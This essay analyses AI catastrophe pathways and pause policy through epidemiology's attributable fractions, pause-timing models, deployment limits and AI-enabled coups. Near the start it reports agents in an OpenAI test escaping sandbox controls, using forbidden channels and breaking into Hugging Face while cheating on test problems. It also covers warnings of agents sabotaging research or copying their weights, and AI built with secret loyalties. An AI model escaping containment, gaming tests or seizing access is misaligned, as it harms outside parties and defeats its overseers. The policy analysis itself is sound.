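In its 2025 warning, METR also suggested that misaligned agents working inside a company might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them. Eighteen months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got around these controls, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use and entered other companies' systems. A main reason was that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their test problems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

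The agents broke into Hugging Face around 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until 20 July. One of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.

A ban on releasing the research model would have prevented none of this. An unreleased model may even be more dangerous in one respect, because companies often weaken its safeguards to learn the full extent of its abilities.

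The harm was far from catastrophic, and an agent that cheats on a test is not necessarily trying to take over the world. Still, the incident undermines the assumption that an unreleased model can't harm outsiders. Some of the conditions for a takeover could be in place before release, including a capable model, a misaligned goal and a connection to other people's computers.

Evaluators have begun to examine this earlier stage. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessments of one model at release.

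### Seizing power with an unreleased model

A small group planning a coup might have good reason not to release its best model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which very advanced AI could help such a group:

- **Open loyalty:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone at an AI company builds a hidden allegiance into systems that governments and armies later adopt.
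- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

AI systems with open or secret loyalties are most dangerous once governments or armies depend on them, but even then they need not be widely used. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

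Exclusive access doesn't require any deployment outside the company. Suppose a company automates its AI research and then replaces its researchers. Its chief executive might then have sole control of millions of AI workers, with no human staff to refuse orders or alert the authorities. The executive could have the AI workers design weapons and robots build them in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company does this after the government tries to break it up, and its robots produce an army of tiny drones.

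Besides very advanced AI, this scenario needs factories, raw materials and electricity, which are harder to hide than software. A head of state who already commands an army might instead use exclusive access to such AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and weaken the courts one step at a time.

### When restricting access adds to the danger

Forethought argues that if everyone had the same abilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country because others could keep it in check. Limited deployment can therefore be a component of the power-seizure pathway. A policy that keeps models away from terrorists may create the last condition an ambitious president or chief executive needs to seize power.

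Banning everyone from using a dangerous ability does not fully solve this problem, because an insider who can get around the safeguards gains exclusive access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but worries that fear of misuse is letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier.

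The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to avoid such a concentration. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main aims. Kokotajlo would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last. They are now doing the reverse, which could leave them with research abilities that nobody else can match.

Broad deployment also spreads knowledge of how AI fails. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that broad deployment and open research would let academics and the public see evidence that only company insiders can see now.

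Critics of diffusion worry that it would also spread dangerous capabilities such as hacking. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* predicts that rivals, and eventually open models, will match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos. Disrupting a country's politics would then take fewer people. A small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disable important computer systems at the right moment, so diffusion could help some coups as well as hinder others.

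As Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A, people all over the world could use the new models, but the models would run in monitored data centres and stay below a shared ceiling on capability. The scenario also keeps publicly released models bad at AI research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, welcomes its attempt to narrow the gap between what insiders and the public can use, but warns that its ban on more advanced open-weight models would force people to rely on computers that governments could monitor. One of the plan's creators replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

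Spreading AI to prevent a coup could also hasten the slow loss of human influence, since it puts capable substitutes for human workers into more institutions. Plan A's citizens' dividend would protect people's incomes, but not necessarily their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which such payments keep people prosperous while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions.

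Forethought proposes different access rules for different abilities. It would share help with strategy widely, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep military research from the public while letting several government bodies monitor it. This seems more sensible than a single rule for all deployment. A legislature, a court and an independent auditor can use a model to keep a president in check without terrorists having access to it. But general-purpose models combine these abilities, so sharing one may mean sharing the others unless the safeguards hold.

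### How this breaks the attributable fraction

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 11 of the 20 catastrophes needed broad deployment, so deployment's attributable fraction was 55%. That calculation assumed that removing deployment could prevent catastrophes but never cause any. Epidemiologists who call some people "doomed" also have a category for people who fall ill only if they are *not* exposed to a factor, which makes the exposure preventive for those people.

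Suppose that restricting deployment gives insiders such an advantage that they seize power in six more of the 100 futures, none of which would otherwise have contained a catastrophe after the restriction. The risk then changes as follows:

| Pathway (all figures invented) | Broad deployment | No broad deployment, simple count | No broad deployment, with extra seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 10 | 5 | 5 |
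| Seizure of power by insiders | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow loss of human influence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident or war through existing systems | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| Attributable fraction | | 55% | 25% |

The restriction still prevents 11 catastrophes, but it adds six, so the net reduction is only five out of 20. More generally, if N points of risk need the component and A points need its absence,

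attributable fraction = (N − A) / P(D)

With 11 extra seizures, the fraction would be zero. With 15, it would be −20%, meaning the restriction would raise the risk from 20% to 24%. Counting the pathways that contain a component can't reveal this, because the extra catastrophes happen only when the component is absent.

A fraction of zero could also mislead because deployment might make no difference, or it might make a large difference in both directions. In the second case, a selective restriction might reduce risk more than a complete one. Suppose a complete restriction would cause 10 extra seizures of power, leaving a total risk of 19%. If companies could withhold only the abilities that help people make pathogens, without giving insiders a useful advantage, they would prevent the three pandemics and leave a risk of 17%.

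The effect of restricting deployment also depends on what happens to capability. If frontier capability were removed and older models were too weak to help insiders seize power, also restricting deployment would prevent the one remaining pandemic without causing any more power seizures. Restricting deployment while a few companies keep building stronger models is much riskier, because every advance widens the gap between the people who can use the models and everyone else.

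## Does a fraction near 100% identify the best target?

Even if every pathway to catastrophe needed frontier capability, it might not be the best target. Every AI system runs on electricity, so electricity is also in every pathway and has an attributable fraction of 100%. The same is true of society's failure to respond in time and of the factories that made the chips, although closing the factories now would leave existing chips working. Nobody proposes abolishing electricity to prevent an AI takeover, so people must choose among necessary causes on some other basis.

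### What "90% environmental" meant

Cancer researchers ran into this problem decades ago. In 1960, the claim that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer attracted wide publicity. Rothman and Greenland call the figure an underestimate. "Environmental" meant anything not genetic, and every case of cancer has at least one such cause, so the correct figure was 100%. By the same reasoning, 100% of cases of any disease are also genetic. They apply this even to death by lightning, since inherited traits such as athletic ability influence who is outdoors in a storm.

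Resources' *Environmental Exposures and Cancer Risks* (1990) explains that many people took "environment" in this claim to mean air, water and soil, and concluded that pollution caused 80 to 90% of cancers. That figure was actually for a category far too broad to regulate. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto had estimated that pollution caused about 2% of cancer deaths.

People can easily make the same mistake about AI. AI as a whole has a fraction of 100% because an AI catastrophe, by definition, has AI as a cause. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations covers something much narrower, so its advocates can't cite the 100% figure to support it.

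A target with a low fraction can still be a good one. Two or three percent of American cancer deaths came to between 9,000 and 13,000 a year. *Resources* adds that existing technology might make some remedies cost-effective, such as modifying homes built on soil contaminated with radon, a radioactive gas.

### Why the fractions can't divide responsibility

Rothman and Greenland imagine two farmers whose fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow shanks in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. The other owns only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The biology is the same on both farms, but each farmer has noticed the component that varies there.

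A cause that never varies is easy to miss. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, quoted in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017), pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, every study would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if AI companies had equally large models but different safeguards, someone comparing them would blame accidents on poor safeguards. They would blame capability if the safeguards were the same and the models differed, even though the same accident could have both causes.

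In a 2015 paper, Tomasetti and Vogelstein treated one cause's share as a limit on the others, as critics of the 40% estimate for occupational cancer had done. According to Krieger, they attributed about two thirds of the variation in cancer risk among tissues to random mutations and concluded that the environment and inheritance explained only the remaining third. Weinberg and Zaykin replied that all prostate cancer depends on a chance event, inheriting a Y chromosome, but may have other causes that doctors can prevent.

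Safety research can likewise address risk that also depends on frontier capability. In the earlier example with invented numbers, perfect alignment would have prevented all ten takeovers, half of the total risk.

### Broad definitions raise the fraction

A broad definition can also produce a high fraction. Levine gives the extreme example of treating "being over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer. Its fraction would be 100%, but we would learn nothing from it about what causes the disease.

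Levine also reports a more general result from *Attributable risk* (Wacholder, Benichou and colleagues, 1994). Broadening the definition of an exposure raises its attributable fraction whenever the newly included people have a higher risk than those who remain unexposed. It also lowers the risk per exposed person, as long as more exposure always means more risk.

Suppose a population of 10,000 contains 1,000 heavy smokers with a 10% risk of some disease, 2,000 light smokers with a 3% risk and 7,000 non-smokers with a 1% risk. That gives 100 + 60 + 70 = 230 cases, an overall risk of 2.3%.

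| Definition of exposure (all figures invented) | People exposed | Risk per exposed person | Risk among everyone else | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoking | 1,000 | 10% | 1.4% | 37% |
| Any smoking | 3,000 | 5.3% | 1% | 57% |

Under the narrow definition, light smokers count as unexposed and raise the unexposed group's average risk to 1.4%. Moving them into the exposed group lowers the unexposed group's risk to 1%, so the fraction rises to (2.3 − 1) / 2.3, or 57%. But it also lowers the exposed group's average risk, because light smokers' risk is only 3%.

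Wacholder and colleagues favoured broad definitions for cases where records of exposure are unreliable. Putting every doubtful case in the exposed group keeps exposed cases out of the comparison group and avoids a biased estimate. This advice about measurement doesn't imply that a government should ban things as broadly as it measures them.

For AI, we can return to the 20 invented catastrophes and add some equally invented numbers of systems:

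| What is removed | Catastrophes prevented | Attributable fraction | Systems given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | 18 | 90% | 50 |
| All AI | 20 | 100% | 5 million |
| All computing | 20 | 100% | 10 billion |

Frontier AI accounts for 18 percentage points of risk, or 0.36 points for each of its 50 models. All AI accounts for 20 points, or 0.000004 points per system. Extending a ban from frontier AI to all AI would remove another 2 points of risk, but people would lose spam filters, translation software and programs that read medical scans. Extending it to all computing would not reduce AI risk any further, and it would shut down payment systems and much of the machinery that supplies food and water, which could itself cause a catastrophe.

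For AI, though, more capability doesn't always mean more risk, as the military pathway showed. A rule against letting AI make launch decisions would cover a mediocre model that controls missiles but not an excellent one that drafts letters, while a limit on capability might do the reverse. So a narrow target doesn't have to be the most capable models.

### Causes and background conditions

People rarely call electricity a cause of computer problems. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) offers an explanation, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. The experts single out the short circuit because they want to know why the house caught fire on this occasion and not on others.

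Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the "causal field". If we ask what causes influenza in human beings in general, the answer is a virus. But the virus can't explain why only some people fall ill when it is present, because it is present throughout that field. This is true even though nobody could catch influenza without it.

Advocates of a halt compare a future in which companies build much stronger models with one in which they don't, so they see capability as the cause. Advocates of resilience assume highly capable models will exist and ask why one society would survive an attack that ruins another, so they treat capability as a background condition and weak defences as the cause. Much of the argument over what "really" causes AI risk may come from the two groups asking different questions.

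Mackie considered it largely arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he also thought that some conditions are real causes that people pass over for practical reasons. Electricity seems to be one of these, since it contributes to every AI catastrophe but giving it up would do far too much harm. To choose a target, we therefore have to ask what we could change and how much harm the change would do.

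### Changing the diet instead of the genes

Phenylketonuria is an example of choosing which necessary cause to target. The disease does damage only when a person has both faulty genes and phenylalanine in their diet. Doctors change the diet because they can't yet change the genes.

The diet is demanding. Penn Medicine reports that current treatments require meticulous, lifelong compliance, which most patients find very difficult. In a study of 129 patients, more than half had blood phenylalanine levels above the recommended range.

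The better target may soon change. Beam Therapeutics (2026), a biotechnology company, announced in June that American regulators had cleared a trial of a gene-editing treatment meant to correct the mutation and let patients eat normally. The company expects to treat the first patients in early 2027. If the treatment works, doctors will have a reason to target the genes instead, even though both fractions will have stayed at 100%.

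A halt to frontier development resembles the diet. It is strict and protects people only while they keep to it, but it might be worth the trouble until researchers find something better. Alignment research resembles the gene therapy, which would deal with the problem at its source but isn't ready. Doctors can use a blood test to check whether the treatment is working, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system is aligned.

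Levine argues that an attributable fraction is of little use for judging prevention until someone names the intervention. Persuading people to eat less, giving them liposuction and subjecting them to a catastrophe could all reduce obesity, but with very different effects on mortality. Similarly, a treaty, sabotage or a worldwide depression could stop companies from training frontier models. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as low under their proposed halt but high if countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

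The chance of success also matters. Suppose component A has a fraction of 100%, but the best available measure has only a 10% chance of removing it and otherwise does nothing. That measure reduces the risk by 10% on average. If component B has a fraction of 40% and a measure against it has a 60% chance of removing it, the average reduction is 24%. B is the better target unless the measure against it costs much more.

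### Pausing electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett of MIRI's technical governance team, thinks AI is becoming too much like electricity to be a sensible target. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he notes that advocates of a pause often say they support technology in general and make an exception only for AI. But simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then be driving nearly all innovation, and pausing it today would be like pausing electricity in 1880, a single technology that many later ones depended on.

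In causal terms, Barnett's point is that benefits have necessary components too. If nearly all future growth needs more capable AI, then close to 100% of the benefits depend on capability, just as close to 100% of the risk may. An ideal target would be necessary for a large share of the risk but only a small share of the benefits.

One reader replied that the economy would still grow by more than 5% a year if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, because people would keep adapting existing AI to robots and other uses. The reader expected robots to take over at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause. Barnett doubted both claims. He answered that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which developers also need to train robots, partly because much of the training data comes from simulations. He conceded that robotics would slow down less than language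 models, since it depends more on collecting data.

The two disagree about how much of the benefit existing models can provide. MIRI's proposed halt would let people keep using those models. The equivalent in 1880 would have been to keep the existing generators and lamps but forbid better ones, which would still have been a great loss.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, another forum post, is more hopeful. It says that after one technology stopped advancing in the past, other industries continued to drive growth and innovation. This is reassuring if AI remains one industry among many, but Barnett argues that it won't. If he is right, a pause will become more expensive every year as more of the economy depends on AI. Someone who fears a takeover could therefore argue for pausing soon.

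The comparison with electric power is weakest on danger, because nobody in 1880 had good reason to think that electricity might kill everyone. Most people would accept slower growth to avoid a substantial chance of that. Barnett replies that new technology has ended whole societies before. Farming led to the violent end of many hunter-gatherer cultures, yet humanity went on, and he thinks digital minds could likewise carry on much of what matters if humanity did not. He expects people and AI to coexist peacefully and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AI turned violent. A reader who cares mainly about people alive today has little reason to accept this risk for faster growth.

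The value of a pause therefore depends on the size of the risk, which the attributable fraction does not measure. Removing a necessary component prevents 5,000 times as much expected harm when the risk is 50% as when it is 0.01%, but requires the same sacrifice. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can agree that frontier capability is part of every pathway and still reasonably oppose a halt.

Removing a shared component would work even if we are wrong about which pathway is the most dangerous. That is a good reason to consider targeting frontier capability, but it applies equally to electricity, which these pathways also share. The case for choosing capability therefore has to rest on other facts, such as that inspectors can count the chips used to develop it and that people could keep the models they already have.

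## Does a pause remove the risk or postpone it?

An attributable fraction of 100% applies to a world where a component is absent for the whole of the stated period. A pause holds back frontier capability only while it lasts, and most people who propose one want development to resume eventually. If the danger then returns unchanged, the pause will only have delayed the catastrophe.

### Prevented cases and delayed cases

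Epidemiologists face the same problem when an exposure makes people ill sooner but they would have become ill anyway. *How many are affected* (Poole, 2010) discusses an imaginary woman who develops liver cancer after four years because she lacks a certain gene. With the gene, she would have developed it after eight. The missing gene raised her risk of cancer within six years but not her risk within twelve, since she would have had cancer by then anyway.

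Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, separate cases that would not otherwise have happened during the study period from cases that an exposure only brings forward. In their example, 24 former soldiers who were near a nuclear weapons test develop leukaemia over the next 20 years, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, then without it only those six would have fallen outside the 20-year period. The usual attributable fraction counts only cases that would not have happened by the end of the period without the exposure, so it is 6/24, or 25%, even though radiation contributed to all 24.

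If an outcome was going to happen eventually, the fraction of cases attributed to a particular cause shrinks towards zero as the period grows. In the nineteenth century, rabies killed everyone who developed symptoms, but they would all have died of something else within 120 years. Over that period, the fraction of their deaths attributed to rabies is therefore zero.

Catastrophe cannot happen if a necessary cause is missing, so permanently removing one would prevent catastrophe rather than postpone it. But a ten-year pause withholds frontier capability for only ten years.

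*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) attributes delayed cases to a second sufficient cause that does not include the exposure, as in the "doomed" futures described earlier. But a catastrophe after a pause needs no second pathway, because the pathway that the pause interrupted can continue to completion once companies resume training.

### A ten-year pause with invented numbers

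Suppose each year of AI development carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through t years is 0.95^t, so the risk over t years is 1 − 0.95^t. Now suppose a pause cuts the risk to zero for ten years, then development resumes and the risk returns to 5% a year. For t > 10, the risk over t years becomes 1 − 0.95^(t − 10). Suppose instead that people use the ten years well, and the risk afterward is only 2.5% a year.

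| Period (all figures invented) | Risk without a pause | Risk if the danger returns to 5% | Attributable fraction | Risk if the danger returns at 2.5% | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 years | 64% | 40% | 37% | 22% | 65% |
| 50 years | 92% | 87% | 6% | 64% | 31% |

Anyone who says that a pause would remove all the risk is describing the first row. If the danger returns to 5% a year after the pause, every catastrophe happens ten years later. Out of 100 futures, 92 would have a catastrophe within fifty years without the pause, and 87 still would with it. In the other five, the pause moves the catastrophe from the fifth decade to the sixth.

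Greenland and Robins suggest that when the timing of a disease matters, measuring the delay directly may be more useful than any fraction. In this example, the pause raises the average wait for a catastrophe from 20 years to 30, or to 50 if the danger afterwards is only 2.5% a year. Even if the pause only delays a catastrophe, it is worth a lot to the people who live through the extra decade, though it also delays whatever good AI would have done for them.

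Halving the danger reduces risk much more than postponing it does, but even then the fraction of risk removed drops to about 10% over a century, because a constant yearly danger almost always produces a catastrophe eventually. Many people instead think of AI risk as a dangerous period that the world has to get through once. Suppose the danger lasts for twenty years of development, after which everyone is safe. Without a pause, the risk is 64%. It is still 64% if nobody learns anything during the pause, because the world goes through the same twenty years later. If the pause halves the danger, the risk falls to 40%, a permanent relative reduction of 38%.

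### Gan's model of the passage

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models such a passage in more detail, from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan scores capability, F, as 0 at the start and 1 at the end. At full speed the passage takes 18 months, but the second half of the scale takes only about three months because better models speed up research.

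The danger at any moment has two sources. State hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having models of capability F in use. Step hazard, k(F), is the danger of advancing to a higher capability, since nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. It accrues per unit of capability gained, so its contribution per month depends on how fast capability is rising, which is dF/dt. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. The equation is

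λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Gan adds up λ over the whole passage to get H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

During a pause the equation changes in three steps:

1. Capability stops rising, so dF/dt is zero and the step hazard disappears.
2. People keep using the existing models, so the state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability.
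3. Safety research continues, so S rises and the danger falls, both during the pause and at every later level of capability.

A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the later danger by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75% (H = 1.39) for one country developing AI alone at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start would lower H to about 0.5 and the probability to about 40%.

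But the 40% is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's estimate for a different policy, under which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assigned that figure to a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how quickly safety knowledge would have to grow. The model therefore shows what follows if a year of research cuts the danger by almost two thirds, but not whether it would do so.

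Gan models two rival countries, one six months behind the other, using inputs described as illustrative. The probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% if both pause for 12 months, 7% if they pause for 24 months, and 2.3% if they pause for 36 months. Some of the inputs change these results considerably. If the passage takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 26%.

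All these results assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the passage, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world from the other's. If both countries must complete it instead, the risk is 79% with a 24-month pause and 99% with a race. The pause then removes only 20% of the risk, compared with 91% under the original assumption.

The gap is so large because most of the danger comes near the end of the passage. If the leader's arrival ends the danger, the follower never goes through its own most dangerous months. Otherwise it goes through them with much less safety knowledge than the leader, because Gan assumes the follower learns at half the leader's normal rate, which amounts to one year's worth of learning in a two-year pause.

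Under the more hopeful assumption, an AI that could end the danger from a rival country's programme might also help its owners to seize power. Gan's hazard covers only catastrophic failures and loss of control, so the 7% remaining risk does not include such a seizure.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

In 2023, opponents of a pause feared a dangerous jump in AI capability when it ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate that year, calls the cause a "compute overhang". A pause might slow the search for better algorithms a little, but chips would keep improving, so companies would start using all the better hardware at once after the pause.

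In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during a pause. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra compute has diminishing returns. After a 24-month pause, AI progress that would have taken 18 months at full speed without the pause takes about 6.5 months.

Yet the equation adds no extra risk for a sudden jump. Apart from the effect of safety knowledge, the step hazard between two levels of capability adds up to the same total however quickly a country moves between them. Faster progress even lowers the total state hazard, because the country spends fewer months at each level. Speed adds risk only by giving researchers less time to learn about safety along the way. If the overhang argument is right that sudden progress is dangerous in itself, Gan's estimates of the risk after a pause are too low.

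The overhang could be far larger under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, because companies would keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks (5 × 5 = 25 times faster). In 2040 it would take less than a day. A country that broke the deal could also immediately start using algorithms that companies had published but were forbidden to use.

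How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was only 10% because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the chips that accumulate during the pause could make one possible and so raise the risk.

Plan A would put the new chips where they are easy to destroy, such as Mongolia and Canada. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a LessWrong post by one of the plan's creators, explains that the United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China but could blow it up before leaving. Both countries would then be left with a smaller stock of chips, divided roughly as it was before the deal.

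Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the explosion could be over or the cheating country could have copied its new models elsewhere. The other country might also choose not to act, because destroying its rival's data centres would mean losing its own, while the cheating country would keep the knowledge it had gained. To stop that country from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

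Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a measure against the takeover pathway would then add a component to the military pathway, because there would be no officer who, like Petrov in 1983, might recognise a false alarm.

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of hardware and let software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could still allow more chips to be built, whereas nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of existing ones. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Limiting chips also makes it less practical to use large models that reason in text people can check, rather than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can read. Forethought isn't certain which approach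 is safer.

### When should a pause end?

A pause needs a rule for deciding when development can resume. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for models in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them contains a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

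Finke assumes a limit on training compute that governments would raise in stages, and grades several conditions for raising it:

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects national sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
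| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition in the table rated high for tracking the risk, which Finke considers the most important quality. But it is harder to verify than a date, and a test can falsely reassure people. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

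The other conditions are easier to manipulate. If companies expect a ban to expire on a set date, they can spend the last months preparing to race. If the ban lasts until incidents stop, someone who wants to keep the ban can cause an incident. Also, a lack of accidents with today's models is weak evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. These conditions would need the member countries' approval. If the countries could not agree by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

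The deadline puts pressure on governments to agree, but it could also end the pause before anyone has shown that development is safe. The agreement may then have achieved only a delay of five or seven years. Raising the limit in stages would at least reduce the effect of the overhang, since companies could not use all their accumulated chips at once.

Plan A avoids the deadline by letting the later pause continue until researchers have solved alignment. Somebody would still have to decide when that had happened, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions.

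Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause might never end. His 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* put the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. Some moratoriums do become permanent bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Others end quickly, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research did.

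Barnett thought a pause on AI would tend to continue by default. A dangerous AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so companies might be unable for decades to prove that a new system was safe. People who wanted to protect their jobs could join the campaign to keep the pause in place. The overhang would make this worse, because a longer pause would lead to a larger jump in capabilities when it ended, which would make governments more reluctant to end it.

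An endless pause, if it held, would remain fully effective against every pathway to catastrophe that needs stronger models. The objection is that it would also give up the benefits of more capable AI. A strict rule for ending a pause could therefore prolong that loss unnecessarily, while a lax one could let development restart with the danger unchanged.

### What has to change before development resumes

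The most obvious requirement is that someone does safety research during the pause. Gan compares two 12-month pauses by the leading country while its rival keeps racing. If the leader moves its research chips to safety work, the risk falls from 80% to 29%. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, the risk falls only to 71%. These figures assume that the leader's arrival ends the danger, and they depend on Gan's generous estimate of what safety research can achieve.

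*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives a great future a 95% chance after ten well-managed years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of simple compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are guesses by one person who helped write the plan, but they imply that most of the benefit of a good slowdown comes from how people use the time.

The research also has to apply to the systems that people eventually build. If researchers had paused before the invention of the transformer, they might have had to throw away much of what they learned. This is an argument for pausing at expert-level AI, as Plan A would, rather than stopping earlier, as MIRI would.

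Safety knowledge gained during a pause must also reach every country that resumes development. In Gan's model, if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and both programmes later run to completion, the risk is 94%. If the follower does its own safety research as productively as the leader's normal programme, the risk falls to 62%. If the follower keeps its weaker safety programme but adopts half of what the leader learns, the risk is 47%. A country that keeps its safety methods secret during a pause could waste much of the pause's benefit.

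Finally, the research has to finish before the agreement fails. One of Plan A's creators estimates a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the yearly chance of failure stayed constant, an agreement would have about a 25% chance of lasting twenty years and a 12.5% chance of lasting thirty. Research that takes thirty years would probably be incomplete when the race resumed.

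With the invented hazard of 5% a year, a ten-year pause would prevent 90% of catastrophes over fifty years only if the later danger fell to about 0.24% a year, roughly a twentieth of its original level. Gan assumes that a year of research cuts the danger by almost two thirds, and at that rate the reduction would take about three years. At a tenth of that rate, the entire pause would cut the danger by almost two thirds and prevent about 45% of catastrophes. Barnett and Scher of MIRI think safety research might need several decades, in which case a ten-year pause would mainly postpone the danger.

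## What stopping would cost

A pause that prevented every AI catastrophe could still do more harm than good, because we would also lose the new medicines, scientific discoveries and faster growth that more capable models might bring. We can't judge that tradeoff from the attributable fraction alone, because it measures only the harm that removing a component would prevent.

A stop is worthwhile if

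F × P × L > B + N

- P is the probability of an AI catastrophe over some period if nobody stops.
- F is the share of that risk the stop would really remove, which is smaller than the attributable fraction if the stop is partial or might collapse.
- L is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy.
- B is the value of the benefits forgone, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe would have prevented them anyway.
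- N is the expected harm from dangers that the stop creates or prolongs.

Suppose F is 90% and L is 100 units. If P is 20%, stopping removes 18 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if B and N total less than 18. If P is 1%, they must total less than 0.9.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Kokotajlo compared a 15% risk of catastrophe to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers a comparison with heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation faces a small daily risk that adds up, while one who accepts might die during surgery but could gain many healthy years. Bostrom considers humanity already ill because about 170,000 people die every day.

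The simplest version of the model includes only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Building it now raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%.

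That figure depends on a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success meant a life expectancy of only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

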